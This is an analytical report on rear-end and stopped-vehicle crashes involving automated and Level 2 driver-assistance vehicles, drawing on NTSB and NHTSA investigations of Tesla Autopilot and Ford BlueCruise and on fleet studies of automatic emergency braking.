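The argument over responsibility also depends on whether people leave automated vehicles as much room as other cars, and several studies suggest that they leave less. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people followed an automated vehicle more closely and accepted smaller gaps around it. Soni's team attributed this to drivers exploiting the vehicle's defensive style. Rahmati and colleagues also measured shorter gaps behind an automated vehicle,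 as did Wen and colleagues in recordings from Waymo's vehicles in ordinary traffic.

At 30 mph, following a tenth of a second closer shortens the gap by 1.3 metres. The hardest stop in the example requires 22 metres. A driver who normally follows 1.7 seconds behind has enough room, but at 1.5 seconds the same driver is about 2 metres short.

People may follow automated vehicles closely for reasons other than exploitation. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) lists an experiment in which people were more comfortable behind an automated vehicle, possibly because it drove more smoothly. In another experiment in the same review, followers responded to how much they trusted the automated vehicle rather than to how it drove. If this is generally true, a company could improve its vehicles' braking without much changing how closely people follow them.

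In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) ran a web-based experiment with 36 drivers. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style were more anxious around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones, and more likely to behave aggressively. Questionnaire answers from such a small group are weaker evidence than gaps measured on real roads.

None of these studies counted crashes. If people do follow Waymo's vehicles more closely, those vehicles should be struck from behind at a higher rate than human-driven ones, other things being equal. For crashes serious enough to matter, the estimates put Waymo's rate at about the human rate or lower, so something may be offsetting the shorter following distance, perhaps smoother braking or fewer sudden stops.

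## Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise crashes into stopped vehicles

In the Level 2 crashes that federal agencies have studied most closely, the assisted car was the striking vehicle, and it often hit a stationary object in plain view. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that most of the drivers reacted late. The NTSB's reconstructions of single crashes show that the driver, cruise control and emergency braking can all fail to brake for the same obstacle.

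### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA opened the investigation because Teslas using Autopilot had run into stopped emergency vehicles. In the crashes with video, drivers should have seen those vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). Automatic emergency braking slowed the Tesla in about half the cases. Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average, which is less time than a surprised driver needs to start braking.

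In June 2022, NHTSA widened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot's design weakened the driver's supervision. It reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes led to 14 deaths and 49 injuries. In another 145 the car lost grip, often on a wet road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off Autopilot's steering by accident.

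Frontal crashes made up 32 percent of the 446 crashes up to August 2022 and 13 percent of the 510 in the following year. This decline is poor evidence that Autopilot had improved, because investigators used video and vehicle logs for the first group but relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives for the second. The second group also included more crashes involving the beta version of Full Self-Driving (60, up from 15), which NHTSA counted separately regardless of what the car had hit.

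For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The last column shows how far a car would travel in those times at a steady 70 mph.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) | 313 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) | 156–313 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) | 63–156 m |
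| Under 2 seconds | 8 (7%) | Under 63 m |

A driver at 70 mph needs about 129 metres to stop, so in 59 of the 109 crashes there was room to stop even at that speed. With three seconds' warning, the same driver would hit the obstacle at about 46 mph, and with two seconds at about 63 mph, unless they steered around it.

These times somewhat favour the investigators' case, because a driver can see a vehicle before they can tell that it has stopped. The main clue is the growth of its image, which is slow at long range. To a driver approaching at 70 mph, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide appears to widen by only a tenth of a degree in the next second from 200 metres away, compared with more than three degrees from 50 metres. But even if recognition took an extra second, about five seconds would still be enough.

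Most of the drivers made little use of the time they had to react. In the 135 crashes with usable records, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. They had still satisfied Tesla's checks on driver engagement.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. The company acknowledged that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its software update was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which features were on. NHTSA closed its investigation of about 2.03 million cars on 25 April 2024 and opened a new inquiry the same day to assess whether the recall had worked. Opening the inquiry was not a finding that the remedy had failed. The 956 crashes all happened before the recall, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked.

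### Culver City, January 2018

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Emergency crews were responding to a collision on the opposite side of the freeway. A fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane, with a police vehicle on the shoulder beside it, according to NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*.

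According to NTSB records cited by Fortune (2019), a large SUV or pickup ahead of the Tesla changed lanes just before it reached the fire truck. The Tesla then sped up and hit the fire truck at 31 mph, although both emergency vehicles had their lights flashing.

Adaptive cruise control normally accelerates in this situation. It slows the car to follow a vehicle ahead and returns to the chosen speed once that vehicle has gone. If it does not register the obstacle beyond the departing vehicle, it treats the lane as clear, and the car speeds up just as the obstacle comes into the driver's view. Stopping from 31 mph takes about 37 metres with the reaction time and braking used earlier, so an alert driver would not have needed to see the truck from far away.

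Accounts of what the driver was doing conflict. The driver said they were looking ahead but saw the truck too late. A witness said the driver was looking down at what seemed to be a mobile device, although the NTSB found no sign of texting. *Feds*, an E&E News report on the findings, lists the radio, a bagel and coffee among the distractions.

The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, and a design that let the driver disengage from driving, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Nobody was hurt, though the same crash at highway speed could have been fatal.

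### San Antonio, February 2024

The two BlueCruise crashes are better documented because the Fords recorded where their drivers were looking. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, and a camera on the steering column checks that the driver is watching the road.

On the night of 24 February 2024, the driver of the San Antonio Ford was following directions to a charging station, shown on the car's central screen. The road was straight and lit, and traffic was sparse. A stationary Honda was visible from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the car's speed. The table combines the gaze records that the NTSB recovered with distances calculated from the impact speed of 74.7 mph.

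| Time before impact | Distance from the Honda | Driver's gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 970 m | Car warns the driver after at least 5 s looking away |
| 8 s | 270 m | Car gives the same warning again |
| 5.0–3.6 s | 167–120 m | Central screen |
| 3.6–3.2 s | 120–107 m | Road |
| 3.2–1.6 s | 107–53 m | Central screen |
| 1.6–1.2 s | 53–40 m | Road |
| 1.2–0.2 s | 40–7 m | Central screen |
| 0.2–0 s | 7–0 m | Road |

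The car needed about 143 metres to stop. It came within that distance of the Honda 4.3 seconds before impact, while the driver was looking at the screen. When the driver first looked back at the road, the car could no longer stop in time, but braking could have reduced the impact speed and steering might have avoided the Honda. The driver did neither, and later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

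A Chevrolet had swerved around the Honda, but the NTSB concluded that the Chevrolet had not hidden the Honda from the Ford. The Chevrolet's driver said the swerve happened 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, so no car was directly in front of the Ford to block the view.

The camera system classified the driver as attentive throughout the final five seconds. It warns only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarts the count. In the final 30 seconds, the driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in total.

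Investigators never learned why the Honda had stopped. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. Investigators also could not tell whether the Ford's sensors had detected the Honda, because the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

The equivalent module worked in the Philadelphia crash. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 after breaking down, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford was travelling at more than 70 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

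| Time before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 86 s | Hands-free mode is on, at 78 mph |
| 26 s | Car warns the driver for looking away |
| 23 s | Driver's eyes are back on the road |
| 2.0–1.8 s | Sensors track a moving vehicle in the next lane, about 71 m ahead |
| 1.6–0.6 s | Sensors register no vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | Sensors register a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
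| 0.2–0 s | System requests a collision warning |
| 0 s | Ford hits the Elantra at 72.4 mph |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. After it left the lane, the system detected nothing for one second, although an image from the Ford's forward camera during that second shows the Elantra about 30 metres away. Automatic emergency braking needed a confidence of 5 to act. Even if it had applied full braking at 15 metres, the Ford would still have hit the Elantra at about 61 mph.

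The curve of the road allowed a view of at least 160 metres, which gave the driver more time to react than the sensors used, although the Genesis may have blocked part of the view. The stopping distance is about 136 metres from 72 mph, which left little margin, compared with about 64 metres from 45 mph. The NTSB could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes because the Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data before impact.

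The gaze camera recorded the driver as looking forward throughout the last five seconds. But its only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and found that the system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windshield. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL; the legal limit is 0.08. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died. In March 2026, Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged the Ford driver with homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

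The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and linked that failure to overreliance on BlueCruise. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed two contributing factors: the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to its speed-limiting feature, which drivers could leave off or set to allow 20 mph above the limit.

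NHTSA began its own BlueCruise investigation in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a step required before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. NHTSA had identified four crashes, including the two fatal ones. In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* asked Ford for more details about the system and described all four as frontal collisions. Four crashes are too few to estimate a rate, especially since Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB.

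### Why stopped vehicles are hard to detect at highway speed

Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is getting closer. A car moving at 60 mph stands out clearly to a car following at 70 mph, because the gap closes at only 10 mph. The gap to a stopped car closes at 70 mph, as does the gap to every sign, bridge and guardrail. Software that braked for all of these would brake constantly, so manufacturers often delay or rule out emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary object.

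Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, which Ford defines as vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. Both Fords were traveling faster than that, so BlueCruise's cruise control would not have braked for the stopped vehicles even if the sensors had worked perfectly, which left only automatic emergency braking (AEB). Ford told the NTSB that it set this limit to avoid false alarms and phantom braking, and that the system is more likely to pick the wrong target at long range.

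An owner can easily miss this limit. The 65 mph rule does not apply to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, because the system has already detected it moving. Months of smooth stops in traffic could therefore lead the driver to believe that BlueCruise handles stopped cars, even though the system detected those cars before they stopped. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph rule.

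At 3 m/s², a reasonable rate for cruise-control braking, a car doing 72 mph needs about 175 metres to stop, but the Ford's records cover vehicles only up to 150 metres ahead. Emergency braking at full strength needs about 60 metres, so the camera and radar must both identify a dark, stopped car on a dark road while it is still at least that far away. In Philadelphia, the camera never identified the Elantra as a threat.

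If a lead vehicle hides a stopped car until it moves aside, most of this distance can already be gone. At 70 mph, a stopped car revealed two seconds ahead is 63 metres away. Full braking takes about 56 metres, which leaves the system 0.2 seconds to detect the car and respond. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, has begun to test this manoeuvre, but only at speeds up to 56 mph and with a revealed vehicle that is still moving.

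The 2022 Mach-E had done well in the AEB tests of its day. The top speed in tests with a stopped vehicle ahead was 25 mph for the federal government and IIHS, and about 50 mph for Euro NCAP. Braking distance from 72 mph is more than eight times the distance from 25 mph, so good results were weak evidence of how the car would perform in either crash. A federal standard that takes effect for most new vehicles in September 2029 will require AEB to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to 90 mph, including at night. It does not specify how much the car must slow down between those speeds.

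Radar filtering can't fully explain the Autopilot crashes, because Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and NHTSA found late or missing driver reactions across all hardware versions. A camera-only system avoids false radar returns but still has to recognise an unusual stationary object, such as a fire truck parked at an angle, in time.

### Why the driver often fails to step in

A Level 2 driver has to watch for a failure that may not come for thousands of miles, and people are bad at this kind of task. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which participants looked briefly at driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. In another study, where half the scenes contained hazards, people detected them much better from brief looks. A glance at an empty motorway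 at night is much closer to the 1 percent condition.

Looking away also slows drivers' responses after they look back at the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances of less than 1.1 seconds. A car at 75 mph travels about 17 metres in that extra half-second. These drivers were steering for themselves, so the study measured the effect of distraction rather than automation.

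Trusting the system makes drivers look away from the road longer and more often. In an IIHS survey, between 12 and 52 percent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving. These owners also did more unrelated activities while driving. Some drivers see a hazard but fail to act because they expect the car to deal with it.

Weak monitoring allows these habits to continue. For years, Autopilot measured attention by small forces on the steering wheel. In the first fatal Autopilot crash that the NTSB investigated, in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on. Even constant contact with the wheel doesn't show that drivers are watching the road, since they can hold it while looking at a phone. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off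 if the driver persisted, while competing systems let the driver make a correction and then resumed. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from staying involved in driving.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a clear improvement, but the two Ford crashes exposed gaps in how Ford's system worked. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. That driver would be watching the road 4 percent of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel 160 metres between glances. Euro NCAP's top ratings require a warning when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds in any 30, and only two seconds of forward gaze resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit. Euro NCAP also tests for a phone held at the top of the wheel, as in the Philadelphia crash.

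All this evidence comes from crashes or experiments, and crash investigators do not see the many times a Level 2 driver braked in time. Drivers without any automation also hit stopped cars while looking at their phones. The investigations are good evidence of how Level 2 supervision fails, but they do not show whether it fails more often than ordinary driving.

### What front damage says about rear-end crashes

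NHTSA's online dashboard, which uses reports up to 15 May 2026, charts crashes separately for ADS and Level 2 vehicles. Its front-damage counts include very different kinds of crash, so they don't show how many cars ran into the vehicle ahead. NHTSA also warns that the damage totals can exceed the number of crashes, partly because one vehicle may have damage in several areas.

Federal crash classifications show how much this matters for ADS vehicles. Espeland counted 144 crashes up to June 2025 in which an ADS vehicle hit something ahead and no other driver was involved. Adding the 12 rear-end crashes in which an ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle gives this breakdown:

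| What the ADS vehicle ran into | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Debris, gates, chains and other objects | 111 |
| Pedestrians and animals | 21 |
| Parked vehicles | 12 |
| Vehicles ahead in rear-end crashes | 12 |

Rear-end crashes make up 8 percent of these 156 forward impacts, or 15 percent if all the parked vehicles were hit from behind. The table also omits head-on and turning crashes, many of which damage the front, so the rear-end share of all front-damaged ADS vehicles is probably even lower.

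The closest detailed figure for Level 2 cars comes from the Autopilot review, which classed 211 of its 956 crashes (22 percent) as frontal. More cars than that probably had front damage, because some Teslas not counted among the 211 lost grip on wet roads and hit barriers nose first. Fewer than 211 were rear-end crashes, since the count includes collisions with pedestrians and crossing trucks.

A struck vehicle can have front damage too. The Elantra in Philadelphia did, because the Ford pushed it into the Prius.

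Front damage shows that the front of the car touched something, so it is a useful first filter. To tell which vehicle struck the other, a researcher also needs to know what the car hit, where the other vehicle was damaged and how both were moving. Comparing automated driving systems with Level 2 systems requires more care, because airbag-based reporting over-represents front impacts among Level 2 cars and Tesla alone accounts for about 85 percent of Level 2 reports.

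### Driver responsibility and foreseeable misuse

Both manufacturers reply that the driver remains in charge. After the Culver City findings, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that Autopilot "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and locks out those who ignore its warnings. Tesla also said that people using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, Ford says its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle."

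This is a correct description of Level 2, and an alert, sober driver would probably have avoided most of the crashes described here or made them less severe, which is why the NTSB lists the drivers first in its findings of probable cause.

Regulators hold that a manufacturer must design for the drivers who will actually use its cars. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on attention with controls that encouraged confidence in the system, and that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". On this view, a car can have a defect even when the driver is at fault. Tesla went some way towards accepting this view in its recall filing.

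Ford has a better defence than Tesla had, since it restricted hands-free driving to suitable highways and monitored drivers' eyes. But its argument that drivers must supervise the system is less convincing because the manual left out an important limitation. Ford knew that its cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling above 65 mph, yet it allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. The NTSB has asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, tighten its speed settings and warn drivers about repeated short glances. It has also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems.

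## Whether automatic braking and Level 2 systems reduce rear-end crashes

The Tesla and Ford investigations could not show how many crashes automatic emergency braking (AEB) and Level 2 systems prevent. Studies of whole fleets are better suited to that question if they measure the two technologies separately. Cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without it. Cars sold with Level 2 features show little clear benefit beyond that of AEB. The available studies don't establish a rear-end crash rate for Level 2 systems while they are engaged.

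These results are easy to confuse because cars with a Level 2 system usually have AEB too. Comparing these cars with the average car therefore partly measures the effect of AEB, which keeps working when the Level 2 system is off.

### How often cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit, holds and analyzes the records, so the carmakers don't see each other's data and the results don't identify brands.

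In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues matched the equipment records of 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers to police crash reports from 13 states. They counted two-vehicle rear-end crashes, excluding parked and reversing vehicles. They had no reliable mileage data, so they used struck vehicles as a proxy for the amount of driving, a method called quasi-induced exposure. They adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather.

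Vehicles with both automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning were the striking vehicle in 49 percent fewer crashes than vehicles with neither (95 percent confidence interval, 48 to 50). With the warning alone, the reduction was 16 percent (13 to 20). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the automatic braking, which doesn't depend on a distracted driver reacting in time.

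PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) repeated the analysis with data covering 98 million vehicles, nine carmakers and 16 states, and the estimate was again 49 percent. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) broke down the same data by injury.

| Model years | Reduction in all striking crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
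|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 45.5% | 49.1% | 36.1% |
| 2021–2023 | 51.6% | 58.5% | 44.3% |
| All, 2015–2023 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |

The improvement in newer cars is statistically clearest when all crashes are counted. It is hard to measure because so few recent cars lack AEB that there is little to compare with the cars that have it. The analysts reduced their estimates for model years from 2020 onwards to avoid crediting AEB with the effects of other improvements in new cars.

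The reduction is larger for injury crashes partly because AEB can prevent the injury without preventing the crash. The collision then still counts as a crash, but not as an injury crash. The benefit is smaller for serious and fatal crashes, and PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers may be part of the reason.

AEB also seems less effective when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck, although these samples were small. PARTS estimated that effectiveness rose by about 4 percent for every 1,000-pound decrease in the striking vehicle's weight. AEB was less effective in full-size pickups than in other vehicle types.

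PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looked for conditions in which AEB might need improvement. The analysts compared how common AEB was among 495,253 striking vehicles and among struck ones. AEB was more common than expected among striking vehicles when the driver was older, the road curved, or ice or snow covered the surface.

AEB probably prevents fewer crashes in those conditions rather than causing more. The earlier estimates by age fit this interpretation, since AEB reduced striking crashes by 52.3 percent for drivers under 25 and by 35.3 percent for those 75 and over. On ice, a car that can brake at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 6 needs four times the braking distance, however promptly the system reacts. About 98 percent of the crashes happened on dry or wet roads, so poor performance in winter has little effect on the overall figure.

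All these studies record whether the factory fitted AEB, not whether it was on. If some drivers had switched it off, the true benefit of working AEB is somewhat larger than estimated. But careful drivers may have been more likely to pay for AEB when it was optional, which would make the estimate too high. This second bias shrinks as AEB becomes standard, but the estimate has stayed close to 49 percent.

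### Whether AEB makes a car more likely to be hit from behind

If AEB brakes harder or later than a driver would, the driver behind may have too little room to stop. The studies above can't test this, because they use struck vehicles to measure exposure and so assume that AEB doesn't affect how often a car is struck.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested the assumption with mileage records for 8.6 million vehicles. Nine carmakers each supplied data on one small SUV and one pickup from model years 2018 to 2023. The rates below come from dividing the published counts.

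| | With AEB | Without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Striking crashes | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Striking crashes per million miles | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Struck crashes | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Struck crashes per million miles | 0.388 | 0.443 |

After adjustment for model year, calendar year, state and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, vehicles with AEB rear-ended other vehicles 50 percent less often per mile than vehicles without it, and were rear-ended 6 percent less often (range 1 to 10 percent). A more cautious calculation, which treated each vehicle separately, widened the range for being rear-ended to between 14 percent less often and 3 percent more often.

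AEB may not have caused the 6 percent difference. The analysts did not know who was driving, on what roads or at what time of day, and the adjustments they could make had already halved the gap from 12 percent. But the result is good evidence against a large increase in the struck rate. Even if AEB raised that rate by 3 percent, it would add about 0.013 crashes per million miles, while halving the striking rate removes about 0.11, roughly eight times as many.

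The result also supports the earlier estimates. An analysis of the same data that did not use mileage found a 48 percent reduction in striking crashes. If vehicles with AEB are struck 6 percent less often, that figure is slightly too low, and the corrected reduction is 51 percent.

Unnecessary AEB braking could still cause some crashes, since rare failures can go unnoticed in a fleet average. The finding also does not settle the argument over unexpected braking by robotaxis, whose software controls the brakes throughout a trip.

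### Cars sold with Level 2 features

Level 2 systems could in principle prevent rear-end crashes that automatic emergency braking can't. They include adaptive cruise control, and drivers using it tend to leave longer gaps and tailgate less, so fewer emergencies should develop.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined whether Level 2 systems reduce rear-end crashes. The study covered 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues, some with ProPILOT Assist, and 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, some with Driving Assistant Plus. It combined police crash reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 with mileage estimated from odometer readings. The main analysis covered freeways and similar roads, where drivers use Level 2 systems most.

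IIHS (2024) gives these results for crashes in which the Rogue was the striking vehicle:

| Equipment | Crash rate compared with Rogues without crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning and AEB | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

The first row agrees closely with the PARTS estimate. On the face of it, ProPILOT Assist adds to the benefit. The rate of striking crashes was 46 percent of the baseline with adaptive cruise control alone and 38 percent with ProPILOT Assist, a further reduction of 17 percent.

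Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have ProPILOT Assist on. The apparent benefit was just as large there. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark.

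Cicchino could not run the rear-end comparison for BMW because the cars with Level 2 also had better AEB. On some models without adaptive cruise control, AEB used only radar and worked only up to 35 mph. With adaptive cruise control, AEB also used a camera and worked at all speeds.

That difference also helps explain an earlier result from insurance claims. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, studied the same models using claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property, which is the damage a striking driver usually causes. These claims were 13 percent lower for BMWs and Minis with warning and AEB, and 25 percent lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding Level 2 brought no further significant reduction. For the Rogue, warning and AEB cut these claims by 8 percent, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist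 reduced them further.

Claims data could easily fail to show a real benefit, however. In 2021, interstates accounted for 26 percent of the miles driven in the United States but only 10 percent of the crashes, according to Cicchino. If drivers used Level 2 for half of their interstate miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, total crashes would fall by only about 1 percent, which would be very hard to detect among thousands of car-park and city-street claims.

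Cicchino's freeway analysis and a study by Leslie and colleagues that Cicchino cites are less exposed to this problem. Leslie and colleagues compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, on limited-access highways and found no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane-departure risk. But these researchers also knew only which systems the cars had, not whether they were on.

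David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a reasonable warning to buyers, but it slightly overstates the evidence on crash rates, because studies of occasional use in cars from 2013 to 2019 can't exclude a modest benefit or harm from newer systems.

### The 54 percent reduction reported in Ohio

Kidando, Kitali and Ngereza (2026) report a much larger effect in *Development of Safety Performance Function Based on Vehicle Automation Levels*, a study of Ohio interstates. In their data, vehicles with driver assistance had about 54 percent fewer rear-end crashes. The study covers any vehicle with at least one of several features, including AEB, adaptive cruise control and even rear cross-traffic alert, which warns drivers who are reversing, so it doesn't measure Level 2 driving, despite its title.

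Another problem is that the researchers' statistical model accounts for total traffic on each stretch of road but not for how much of that traffic had these features. Of 32,670 rear-end crashes between 2017 and 2023, 10,199 involved at least one vehicle with such a feature and 22,471 involved none. The first number is 45 percent of the second, almost the same as the 46 percent ratio the model produced.

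If the features had no effect and 17 percent of vehicles had them, the chance that neither vehicle in a two-vehicle crash had them would be 0.83 × 0.83, or about 69 percent. The other 31 percent of crashes would involve at least one equipped vehicle, which is the share Kidando and colleagues found. If more than 17 percent of vehicles in traffic had the features, the features may have helped, but the crash counts alone can't establish this. The method also counts a crash against driver assistance even when the equipped car was the one struck.

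The 54 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of what driver assistance prevents, and its similarity to the PARTS result is not enough to confirm that result. The statistical model may still be useful for predicting where rear-end crashes will happen.

### Tesla's crash rates with Autopilot on

Tesla's quarterly safety reports came closer to the right comparison because they gave separate crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined the figures for July 2018 to December 2023 and found that Tesla had revised its past results in January 2023.

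Tesla originally divided driving without Autopilot into two categories, according to whether "active safety features" such as AEB were in use. The revision merged them. The table shows simple averages of the quarterly rates for the 11 quarters up to March 2021, the period both versions cover.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 27.6 | 27.0 |
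| Without Autopilot, active safety features on | 48.7 | — |
| Without Autopilot or active safety features | 69.7 | — |
| Without Autopilot, all driving | — | 71.3 |

Before the revision, readers could compare Autopilot's crash rate with that of ordinary driving in a Tesla with active safety features on. Autopilot's rate was 43 percent lower. After the revision, the only available comparison showed a rate 62 percent lower, although Autopilot's own rate had hardly changed.

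In eight of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced. An average can't be higher than everything that goes into it, so Tesla must have changed the underlying crash or mileage data. The company said it had removed duplicate reports, crashes in which no airbag or other active restraint deployed, and invalid mileage records, but it did not publish the counts.

In the quarter where the numbers are most consistent, they imply that Teslas travelled about six times as far without active safety features as with them. That is implausible because AEB in a Tesla turns on by default at the start of every drive. In one survey of cars at dealers' service departments, 93 percent of front crash prevention systems were on. Goodall considered whether Tesla had used an unusual definition or left out some of the data, but could not tell which.

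Road type is a bigger problem for the comparison. Until November 2022, drivers used Tesla's Level 2 systems almost entirely on freeways, while driving without Autopilot included city streets and junctions. Nationally, interstates account for 26 percent of miles but only 10 percent of crashes, which implies a crash rate 62 percent below the average for all roads. Autopilot's apparent advantage after the revision is also 62 percent. The exact match is a coincidence, since Tesla counts only the more severe crashes and its customers' mix of roads is unknown, but road type alone could produce a gap of this size. In a separate analysis that Cicchino describes, Goodall adjusted Tesla's rates for freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

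Driver age could also distort the comparison. In data PARTS published in 2026, drivers aged 14 to 24 made up 24.3 percent of striking drivers but 11.7 percent of struck drivers. Drivers aged 35 to 54 made up 30.4 percent of striking drivers and 40.1 percent of struck drivers. With struck vehicles as the measure of exposure, the younger group hit the vehicle ahead about 2.7 times as often as the older group. Tesla's averages don't separate drivers by age, so if young drivers account for a smaller share of the miles on Autopilot, its crash rate will look better for that reason alone.

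Vehicle age matters mainly in comparisons between Teslas and the national average, which includes many old cars without AEB. The MITRE mileage data suggest that such comparisons can be misleading. Even without AEB, the fairly new SUVs and pickups in that data struck another vehicle only half as often as they were struck, whereas the two numbers must be about equal across all vehicles. The main strength of Tesla's figures is that they compare Teslas with other Teslas, which largely avoids this problem.

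Tesla counts a crash only if an airbag or another active restraint deploys, so its crash rates leave out many crashes that appear in police records. Comparing its rates with those for police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look safer than they are. Tesla applies the same threshold with and without Autopilot, but, like other airbag-based reporting, it probably misses many crashes in which a Tesla was struck from behind. The rates also combine crashes of every type, so they don't show how often a Tesla on Autopilot hit the vehicle ahead.

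Since these figures stop at the end of 2023, they are also a poor guide to the software that Tesla's customers use now.

### What it would take to measure the engaged rate

The most direct evidence on engaged systems is about hard braking, not crashes. In a study of Cadillac drivers by LeBlanc and colleagues, cited by Cicchino, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise engaged than in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone, under similar conditions. This is mildly encouraging, because hard braking often means a driver followed too closely or noticed something late. But neither of the Fords in the fatal BlueCruise crashes braked before impact, so a count of hard braking would have missed the most serious failures of Level 2 supervision.

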